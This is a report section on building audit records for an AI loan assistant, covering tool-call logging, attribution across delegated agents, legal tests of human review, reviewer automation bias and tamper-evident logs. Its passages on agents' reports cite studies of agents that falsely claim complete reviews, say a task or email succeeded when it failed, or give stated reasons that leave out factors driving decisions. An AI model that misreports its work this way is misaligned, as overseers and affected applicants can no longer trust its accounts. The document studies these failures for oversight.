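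Each attempted tool call needs its own entry, even if it fails or is blocked. The specification encourages applications to pass tool errors to the model so that it can try again with different values. Suppose the assistant first entered "2,600", the calculator rejected the comma, and the assistant then entered 2400. Without a record of the failed attempt, an auditor couldn't tell that the assistant had started with the correct income. A blocked call never reaches the tool, so it will be missing from any log that begins at execution. If the assistant requested another customer's file and the check blocked the request, no data leaked, but the bank would still want to find out why the assistant requested it.

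Recording separately when a tool call was proposed, permitted and executed shows how long it waited. The wait matters because an account balance that was correct when the model proposed a payment may be wrong an hour later, when someone approves it.

### OpenTelemetry's tool-execution span

OpenTelemetry's standard span for running a tool covers only part of this.

| Field | When to record it | Calculator call |
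|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | If the call failed | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `debt_ratio` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available | `call_7f3a` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended if available | "Divides monthly debt payments by monthly income" |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended if available | `function` |
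| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the developer opts in | `{"monthly_debt": 1080, "monthly_income": 2400}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the developer opts in | `{"ratio": 0.45}` |

The arguments and result of a tool call are not recorded by default, so a bank that wants an audit record has to turn on recording for them or store the same content elsewhere.

The tool span describes the executed call. The spans for the model requests before and after it record the proposed call and the returned result, in message fields that are also optional. If all these fields are enabled, an auditor can use the call identifier to compare what the model proposed, what ran and what came back. The tool span's result field is for successful calls only. When a call fails, the span holds only an error class such as `timeout`, and the error text sent to the model is in the messages.

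The tool-execution span has no standard fields for the permission check, the tool's version, the account that made the call, the number of attempts or any lasting effect, so the bank has to add them. OpenTelemetry defines a field for the full definitions of all the tools available to a model, but recommends against filling it by default because it could be large. As with policy passages, the bank can store each definition once and refer to it by hash.

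### Calls that read and calls that change something

Unlike a call to the calculator, a call that sends the refusal letter, changes the applicant's record or makes a payment has an effect that remains even if the bank later deletes the run. The record of such a call should include the value before and after the change, the receiving system's own reference (such as a letter number), and whether anyone has reversed the change.

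The record of a tool call also needs a matching record in the receiving system, because a tool may report success before the action is complete. A letter service, for example, might report success when it has placed a letter in a queue, and the letter could still fail to go out. The letter service's own record also gives the date of sending, which may start an applicant's deadline for a complaint.

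Comparing the two systems also exposes gaps in the assistant's log. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions, would measure completeness as the share of calls seen by the receiving system that have a matching log record. If the letter system shows 1,000 letters from the assistant's account and the log accounts for 990 of them, completeness is 99%, and ten people have received letters that the bank can't trace to a decision. *Mandato* sets a target of 100% and treats any gap as a defect, but it only describes a planned evaluation and reports no results. It is also worth checking for logged letters that are missing from the letter system, since these probably never went out. Both checks are much easier if the letter system stores the call identifier.

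Retries are riskier with these calls. If the connection breaks after the letter goes out but before the assistant receives confirmation, a second attempt could send a second letter. A common precaution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one action, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Recording the key also lets an auditor see when several log entries refer to the same intended letter.

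To separate the two kinds of call, a bank could start from MCP's tool annotations, which are labels a server can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. A tool without labels is treated as one that may change things, possibly destructively, and isn't safe to repeat. But the labels are only hints. Many servers omit them, and nothing forces a tool to behave as labelled (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The bank should therefore classify its tools itself, and check for less obvious changes. A credit check, for example, can leave a mark on the applicant's credit file that other lenders see, even though it seems only to read data.

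### Who asked whom

One party can make a tool call under another's authority. An assistant may act through its own account or use the access rights of the employee who started it. If the record contains only the employee's login, an auditor could conclude that the employee sent a letter that the assistant had sent. The permission request in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* names both the agent and the user, along with the tool, its arguments and details of the session.

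Accounts alone aren't enough when agents ask other agents to act. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party component to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, or that the software chose the component during the run. This gap is easy to miss because the log still identifies a caller.

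The same could happen with the loan. Suppose the assistant asks a separate document agent for the applicant's income. The payslip shows €2,600 before a pension contribution and €2,400 after it, and the document agent returns €2,400. If the assistant asked for "the amount paid into the account", the document agent answered correctly and the mistake was in the request. If the assistant asked for "monthly income as defined in the lending policy", the document agent picked the wrong line. A log that records only the last caller would implicate the document agent in both cases, so in the first case the bank might spend weeks improving an agent that already works.

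To avoid this, the record of each delegation needs:

- who made the request, and for which person or case;
- the request's exact wording;
- who received it, and with what permissions;
- the answer that came back.

Trace identifiers can link these records, but they don't include the wording of the request. They also don't help much if every agent uses the same service account, because the identity field will then be the same in every record.

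Nian and colleagues propose an attribution measure that counts only complete chains of responsibility, so a log that names only the last caller would score zero on delegated actions. They consider the problem unsolved in practice, even in their own gateway, Aegis. When several agents contribute to one result, there is no single chain to recover, and the record has to show a network. An agent's name is also of limited use unless the bank can look up who configured that agent and who approved its permissions.

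### Agents' reports of what they did

Many agents end a task with a summary of what they did. The summary is often wrong, though it is easier to read than a trace.

The most direct evidence comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once. They then used the recorded tool calls to check which files each agent had opened, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

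In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, so about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

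Delegating to subagents did not make the agents' reports more honest. In a second experiment with six of the models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Agents with subagents were more likely to open every file, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

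These rates don't transfer directly to lending. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. An AI judge classified the reports. Checking one applicant's income is a much shorter job than reviewing a code repository, but an assistant that has to read 60 pages of bank statements is closer to the conditions they tested.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated how well a task had gone. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a flight reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through, but no such message appeared in the tool's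 output. The agent then added the trip to a real calendar, using reservation details it had never seen.

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, tells its annotators to judge an action separately from the agent's later report of it. In one example, an email tool returns a failure but the agent tells the user that the email was sent. An audit record should also keep actions and reports separate. If the bank fills in "letter sent" from the assistant's summary, it records the assistant's claim where the letter system's confirmation should be.

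### Models' reasons for their answers

A trace can show what an agent did, but it doesn't directly show why the model preferred one answer to another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like an explanation of the decision. Researchers test whether it is one by changing one thing in the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

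In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of hiring, university admissions and loan applications that differed in one respect. They looked for factors that shifted decisions but were rarely among the models' stated reasons. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In the pairs where the decision flipped, religion was among the stated reasons only 12.4% of the time.

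In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's explanation for refusing one was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, while its explanation for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the ratio. Either explanation would look sensible on its own. The stored reason in the bank example, "refuse, debt ratio too high", may therefore not explain why the model refused the application.

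The study is limited by its artificial applications, its use of AI judges to decide whether the reasoning cited a factor, and its reliance on models from 2025. A shift of 3.7 points across thousands of applications also can't show that religion affected any particular applicant. Still, the study shows that an auditor could read every explanation in the file and miss a factor that was changing decisions.

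Newer kinds of model haven't removed the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier experiments which found that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models given a hint sometimes acknowledged it in their private reasoning but left it out of the visible answer. A bank that stores only the answer would lose the more informative of the two texts. The study also found large differences between model families, so testing one supplier's model reveals little about another's.

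There is still a good case for keeping the reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanations help others predict how it will behave. For some combinations of model and task, however, the explanations didn't help, and some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The paper attributes most of the failures to the difficulty of putting the relevant reasoning into words rather than to attempts to hide social bias.

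This is compatible with the results on loans, since an explanation can be informative on average and still leave out something important. Reasoning text is most useful to an auditor as a guide to what to check. If the assistant had written "income after pension contribution: €2,400", the auditor would know which payslip figure to check and could settle the matter from the payslip and the tool call. The bank should store the reasoning text in a field labelled, for example, "model's stated reasoning", and never copy it into the fields for what ran, what came back or why the bank refused the loan.

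### What it costs to record a call before it runs

A log written after a call can miss an action that has already taken effect, because the system may crash before writing the entry. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database loses its last few seconds of entries, leaving no record of who authorised the refund. In one test, Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five crashes, it lost seven decisions that the requesting program had already received.

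Recording each call before it runs avoids this but delays every call. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for Aegis, which includes reading the arguments, sending them to the checking service and applying the rules. At that rate, a loan run with three tool calls would take about 25 milliseconds longer.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. At Aegis's rate of 1.2%, a bank making 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 of them blocked or waiting for a person. That rate is based on only six wrongly flagged calls out of 500, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 2.6%, or 50 to 260 calls a day. The test used calls such as database queries and file reads, not calls to lending tools, so a bank would have to measure the rate on its own calls before deciding how many people it needs to handle the flagged ones.

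Writing an audit entry to memory is much faster than writing it to a database, but an entry in memory is normally lost if the machine crashes. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing an entry to memory took 39 to 56 microseconds, while writing one to a database in a real product took a median of 6.34 milliseconds, over a hundred times longer. The database figure is based on only 20 writes.

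Shaw also measured performance under load. At 20 decisions a second, the median response took 28 milliseconds, and saving the record took up about 45% of the server's time. One customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before more than 1% of responses took longer than half a second, although this limit varied from 19.4 to 63.9 between repetitions on the same laptop. A bank that handles 10,000 applications in an eight-hour day, with three tool calls each, needs only about one decision a second. But when messages to and from the database each took an extra 50 milliseconds, the software managed only about 1.1 decisions a second, barely enough for that bank. The database should therefore be close to the software that writes to it.

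A harder choice is whether to let a tool call run when the system can't record it. Stopping the call prevents a gap in the record, but it means that a logging fault interrupts the service. For a loan, stopping is the better choice, because an applicant can usually wait an hour for an answer, and a refusal that nobody can explain is worse than a late one. A hospital might reasonably let the call run when a tool is looking up a patient's allergies in an emergency, and have the software mark that the call went unrecorded. Organisations need to make this choice deliberately, because the default may not suit them. The software Shaw tested lets calls run unless the customer changes the setting.

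## Recording the hand-off to a human reviewer

Records of the policy search and the calculator call can show how the assistant arrived at "refuse", but not whether the reviewer who confirmed the refusal in 41 seconds made a decision or only passed one on. The bank's legal position partly depends on this difference, so the legal tests are a good guide to what the hand-off record needs to contain.

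### When human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the result. These restrictions do not apply when a bank's staff actually make the decision, so banks have an incentive to overstate their reviewers' role.

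The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, the agency would have avoided the rules by describing its score as preparation for the lender's decision, and the lender generally could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

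As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this conclusion rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. The same software could therefore make decisions at one bank and give advice at another. The judgment is a limited guide to the loan refusal because it concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court did not say how much review is enough when a bank's own employee makes the final decision. Near-total agreement also need not mean that reviewers are simply deferring to the system, since they should agree with one that is nearly always right.

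According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022. As of October 2026, Uber had appealed and no court had given a final ruling.

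Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets reviewers understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. For lending systems, these duties start in December 2027. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Two people must separately verify a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and border control.

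*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, because the design of the system and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance. The paper also doubts that a duty to enable awareness of automation bias would be easy to enforce. An auditor can check that a reviewer attended a course on automation bias, but can't tell from a log whether the reviewer was thinking about it during a particular review.

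The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and not to earlier decisions, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as more permissive, with safeguards in place of a general ban. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator sets out what it expects of the person involved, who should:

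- assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

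The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft and says it will inform a statutory code of practice. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

A UK bank might also argue that the loan assistant only applied a rule set by people, but this would probably fail. Under the draft, merely applying a rule that a human has already set is not a decision by the system, as when a shop accepts only certain payment cards. The 43% debt limit is such a rule, but the assistant also chose which policy to apply and which income to use, and both choices were wrong. The draft also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

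### Five things to show

Taken together, the EU and UK rules suggest five things that a bank should be able to show about its reviewers.

| To show | In the record of the case | Kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewer's role; responses the screen allowed | Who may overturn a recommendation; any target or penalty that discourages it |
| Competence | Reviewer's identity | Training and experience |
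| Information | What the screen showed; sources available and opened | The system's known limits |
| Time | When the review started and ended; caseload | How long a proper check takes |
| Real possibility of a different outcome | First judgement, decision, reasons, escalations | Past overrides; results of tests with wrong recommendations |

The list includes time because reviewers need it to take the relevant data into account. The entry on penalties comes from the ICO's 2019 advice, summarised by Data Protection Report (2019), that reviewers need to be confident that overriding the system will not count against them. In the same advice, the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

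Evidence of human review has to exist for each applicant, because one process can treat people very differently. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO examined employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. In the paper's case study, a manager studies the candidates the tool marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

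An average review time can hide very short reviews. If a manager spends nine minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is 112 seconds per candidate, which looks reasonable.

### The 41-second confirmation in full

A good record of the loan review might look like this. The details are again invented.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Case and run | Case number; trace identifier of the recommendation on the screen |
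| Reviewer | Staff number; loan officer; may overturn a refusal for a loan of this size |
| Start | 14 September 2026, 13:47:20 UTC |
| Shown on opening | "Refuse, debt ratio too high"; buttons marked "Confirm" and "Change" |
| Available on request | Income, ratio and limit used; payslip; current lending policy |
| Opened | None |
| Judgement before seeing the recommendation | Not requested |
| Response | Confirmed at 13:48:01 UTC, as a single case |
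| Corrections to the data | None |
| Reason | "Agree with recommendation", already selected when the screen opened |
| Work needed to respond | Confirm: one click. Change: written explanation |
| Escalation | None |
| Time on this case | 41 seconds; no earlier visits |
| Caseload | 240 cases assigned that day |

The record of what the reviewer saw and did is more damaging than the 41 seconds. The reviewer saw a conclusion with no figures, did not open the payslip or the policy, and accepted a reason that the software had filled in. Nothing on the opening screen could have revealed either mistake, however long the reviewer looked at it.

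Some of this evidence suggests a problem with the bank rather than the reviewer. A reviewer with 240 cases in a seven-hour day has 105 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The bank also made agreement easier than disagreement by asking for an explanation only when a reviewer changed the outcome. Even a reviewer with full formal authority to change outcomes could learn within a week that doing so meant falling behind.

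The bank can record what the reviewer saw by saving an image of the screen or, to use less storage, the version of the screen layout and the values that filled it. The record needs to distinguish what was visible at once from what the reviewer had to click to see. A record that only lists "payslip" among the available information would make this review look much better informed than it was.

A log entry showing that the reviewer opened a payslip doesn't prove that they read it. If the log shows that they never opened it, that is usually stronger evidence that they didn't read it, unless they could have seen the same document on paper or in another system.

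The review timer can keep running while the reviewer is at lunch, so the software should record when the case was in the background or the computer was locked. It should also mark batch responses and record the batch size. Otherwise, approving 50 cases with one click after ten seconds could be misread as 50 separate reviews of 0.2 seconds each.

Recording only whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the system's output leaves out corrections. Suppose the reviewer had opened the payslip and corrected the income to €2,600. The ratio would have fallen to 41.5%, still above the 40% limit in the outdated policy, and the reviewer would reasonably have confirmed the refusal. A record of the final response alone would not show that the reviewer had found one of the two mistakes.

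If a reviewer escalates a case to a manager or specialist, the record needs to include the question, who received it, the answer and how long each step took. Otherwise, a case refused by default because nobody answered could look as if it had received a second opinion.

### Free text, codes and judging first

The loan record contains a reason that says nothing about the loan. A bank has several ways to get a better one.

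| Method | What an auditor gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Details that nobody anticipated | Slow to write and hard to compare; easy to paste or have an AI write |
| Fixed codes | Counts across thousands of cases | The list can supply a reason the reviewer never had |
| Judging first | The reviewer's view before the recommendation could influence it | Takes longer; the reviewer has to work from the file |

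Free text is most valuable for overrides, since an unexpected reason may reveal a fault in the system. Codes suit routine confirmations, as long as none is preselected. But a confirmation with the code "debt ratio too high" only repeats the recommendation. A question with a checkable answer, such as "What monthly income does the payslip show?", would be more useful. In the loan case, an answer of "€2,600" would have exposed the mismatch with the calculator's €2,400, while "€2,400" would have been evidence that the reviewer had not looked at the payslip.

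Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a bank can expect complaints from its staff.

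Having reviewers judge first also measures the assistant's influence, which the other two methods cannot do. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 cases before seeing the recommendation and would approve 40 that the assistant then recommends refusing. If the reviewer switches to refusal in 36 of the 40, the assistant has a lot of influence. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the switches were correct, so someone has to check the 36 files. Because judging first takes longer, a bank could use it for a random sample of cases and rely on codes and factual questions for the rest. The sample could not supply the missing evidence for those other cases, though.

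### Reviews that took seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx to help its doctors deny claims. According to ProPublica, company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

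The caseload would have raised suspicion even without the timing data. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to ProPublica. If that director had spent 160 hours on nothing else, each claim would have received an average of about 9.6 seconds.

The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit that two Cigna plan members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, brought in federal court in California. They accuse Cigna of denying claims without the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna says that it uses the technology to verify coding, and that the check comes after treatment and so denies nobody care. OPB reports that Cigna also denied it was cutting costs at patients' expense. In March 2025 the court allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the accusations were true.

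Cigna's defence is partly persuasive if the check only compares a procedure code with a list of approved diagnoses, since a doctor may add little to that comparison. But the company then has to defend an automated rule, and can't also cite the doctor's signature as evidence of medical judgement.

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, is more about whether staff could overrule the tool than about how long they spent on each case. In November 2023 the estates of two deceased members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The medical news site STAT had reported that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, staff would have had little freedom to disagree with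 the tool, even with hours to review each case.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The court has not found that the tool made the decisions.

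The complaint also alleges that patients won over 90% of their appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure would not show how many of all denials were wrong. In the interview broadcast by OPB, the presenter cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. An organisation that relies on appeals to reveal poor review will therefore miss most of it.

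### Experiments on reliance

Lawsuits contain allegations about particular companies. Experiments can show more directly whether people catch bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is bad.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 20.7.

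The trial was small and used written cases, so the exact difference in scores may not carry over to a clinic, and is even less likely to carry over to a bank. But the faulty advice lowered the scores of doctors who had both professional expertise and recent training, which casts doubt on using a training certificate as the main evidence of competent review.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI, which in some conditions favoured a particular race. Participants who had no AI, or one without a racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The choices did not affect the participants' own careers or colleagues, and real recruiters might take more care. Participants also had far fewer applications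 to review than many recruiters do.

Neither experiment gives a rate that a bank can apply to its own reviewers, but a bank can use the same method, which is to change the advice and measure the effect on decisions.

### What an override rate hides

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Many organisations would measure this first, and it is easy to calculate from the hand-off records, but it can't show whether reviewers changed the right recommendations.

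Suppose a bank's assistant makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers override 40, and 30 of those are wrong. The override rate is 40/2,000, or 2%, while the share of errors caught is 30/100, or 30%. The reviewers also turn ten correct recommendations into wrong decisions. With 70 errors missed and ten added, the bank ends up with 80 wrong decisions instead of 100.

Other teams could have similar override rates with very different results:

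| Team | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Override rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 30 | 2% | 30% | 80 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 5 | 2% | 5% | 130 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1% | 100% | 0 |

Team B has the same override rate as team A, but the bank's decisions are worse than if the assistant had made them alone. Team C has the lowest rate and a perfect record. The table assumes each case has only two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong recommendation always corrects it.

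An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is worth an auditor's attention, and so is a sudden fall in the rate after managers raise the caseload. But the rate becomes misleading when a bank presents 2% as proof that its reviewers are independent, or sets 5% as a target.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The bank cannot calculate the share of errors caught from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. It can estimate the share by having experts recheck a random sample. But if only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the experts would have to check about 1,000 files to find 50 errors, so planting cases with known errors takes less work.

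Suppose the bank mixes 50 wrong recommendations into its reviewers' normal work, and the reviewers catch 15. The estimated catch rate is 15/50, or 30%. With only 50 cases, luck could have moved the result a good deal in either direction. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.30, n is the 50 planted cases, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is about 19% to 44%. The bank could not tell from this test whether its reviewers catch a fifth of errors or two fifths, but it could rule out that they catch most of them. With 200 planted cases and 60 caught, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

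The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many errors nobody has found. If reviewers corrected 30 real errors and catch about 30% of them, there were probably around 100 in total. Using the ends of the interval instead of 30% gives a range of about 70 to 160 for that total.

This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A monthly income of €24 would be easy to catch and would make reviewers look more careful than they are. A fairer test would copy errors the bank has already seen, such as an outdated policy or income after pension contributions. The test should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, because a reviewer may check one carefully but not the other. The bank should also report the catch rate for each kind of error, since 30% overall could mean that reviewers catch most income errors and no policy errors.

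The test cases need fictional applicants, or a block that stops any letter or credit check from reaching a real person. Each also needs a hidden label in the records. Without it, a later auditor could mistake the 50 deliberate errors for real ones, or count the test cases in the bank's refusal statistics.

Planted cases are a poor way to rank individual reviewers because each reviewer sees too few of them. If a reviewer catches one of five planted errors, the catch rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 62%. Planted cases are much better suited to comparing screen designs or caseloads across a whole team.

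### Short reviews and gaming

A reviewer can sometimes do a good review quickly. They may have studied the file the previous day, or the decision may be easy because the applicant's debt payments are larger than their income. An experienced loan officer also finds the right line on a payslip faster than a new one. The record should therefore include earlier visits to the case and calls with the applicant. In the loan case, the entry "no earlier visits" rules out the most obvious innocent explanation for the short review, which is that the reviewer had already studied the file.

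A bank can interpret review times more easily if it measures how long the necessary steps take. Without that measurement, it can say only that a 41-second review seems short. If experienced staff need at least 90 seconds to open the payslip, compare the income and check the policy date, the reviewer could not have done all three in 41 seconds.

Turning the measurement into a rule would make it unreliable. If managers require two minutes for each case, some reviewers will just leave the screen open for that long. If managers count opened documents, reviewers will open and close them. A quota for overrides would encourage people to change borderline cases at random. An auditor can look for signs of this, such as many reviews ending just after the required minimum. Planted cases are harder to game because a reviewer has to find the error, although colleagues may warn each other about a fictional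 applicant they recognise.

### Monitoring and blame

These records describe the reviewer in as much detail as they describe the applicant. They show how fast reviewers work, which documents they skip and how often they disagree with the software, and a manager could use this information to discipline or dismiss them. Reviewers who expect that will protect themselves. Some would open every document just to look thorough, and others would agree with the software because only overrides attract attention.

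A detailed hand-off record can also make the reviewer the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. In the loan case, the bank left an outdated policy in its index, let the model enter the income, hid the figures behind a click and assigned the reviewer 240 cases in a day. If the bank's log covers only the reviewer's 41 seconds, investigators will naturally conclude that the reviewer was careless.

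Recording the organisation's choices in as much detail as the hand-off protects reviewers better than leaving out the hand-off record. Without that record, reviewers would have no evidence that the screen hid the figures or that the workload was impossible. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic whose leaders record that they expect doctors to review and edit every note the AI drafts. A bank that records such an expectation should also record who set the caseload, what review time they assumed, and who approved the screen.

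The bank should also limit who can see individual reviewers' records. Managers can learn most of what they need from team figures, and an investigator can ask for one person's records when a decision is in dispute. The bank could agree in advance with staff representatives not to discipline anyone on the basis of review times or planted cases alone. It would lose little by agreeing to this, since five planted cases are too few to distinguish a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

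## Keeping the records intact, private and available

The records of the search, the calculator call and the review would all be evidence against the bank in a dispute over the loan, and the bank's own staff control them. An employee could change "version 14, limit 40%" to "version 15, limit 43%" in the search record. The refusal would then look correct, because the recorded ratio of 45% is above both limits. Records are tamper-evident if an auditor can detect a change like this.

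The same records contain the applicant's income, bank statements and perhaps details of an illness, so the bank also has to restrict who reads them and delete them on time. Deleting records from a log that reveals every change is awkward, so the bank has to plan for both deletion and change detection before it stores the first record.

### Chaining the records together

A cryptographic hash function computes a short fingerprint of a text, called a hash. SHA-256, for example, produces a 32-byte hash for a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same hash should be infeasible.

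To link the loan's three records, the bank includes each hash in the calculation of the next:

```
h1 = H(record 1)         policy search
h2 = H(record 2, h1)     calculator call
h3 = H(record 3, h2)     review
```

Suppose the employee now changes the policy version in record 1. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Hash | Stored at the time | Recalculated after the change |
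|---|---|---|
| h1 | 7c1e | b940 |
| h2 | 03fa | 5d27 |
| h3 | e86b | 91c4 |

An auditor who recalculates h1 gets b940, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If the employee has also replaced the stored h1, the mismatch moves to h2, because the original h2 was calculated from the original h1. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every later hash in the log.

A computer can do that in seconds for a small log, and the new chain will be internally consistent. The only sign of the change is that the chain now ends in 91c4 instead of e86b. An auditor will notice only if somebody kept a copy of e86b where the employee couldn't reach it.

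### Signatures, timestamps and outside deposit

A digital signature links a hash to the holder of a private key. The bank signs h3 with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who gets into the log store without the private key can rebuild the chain but can't sign the result. Anyone who controls the private key, including the bank, can do both, so a signature doesn't protect an applicant against the bank.

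To get a trusted timestamp, the bank sends the hash h3 to an outside service, which adds the date and time and signs the combination with its own key. The service never sees the records. In the EU, a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised provider carries a legal presumption that the time is accurate and the data unchanged. A timestamp shows only that the hash existed by the stamped time, so if the bank waits until Friday to stamp Monday's records, it has four days to rewrite them.

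A dishonest bank could also prepare two versions of the log, have both stamped, and later produce whichever suits it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, deal with this by requiring the log's owner, whom they assume to be completely untrustworthy, to issue a signed hash of the whole log after each new entry. The owner can publish these hashes so that every auditor gets the same ones, or recipients can compare their copies.

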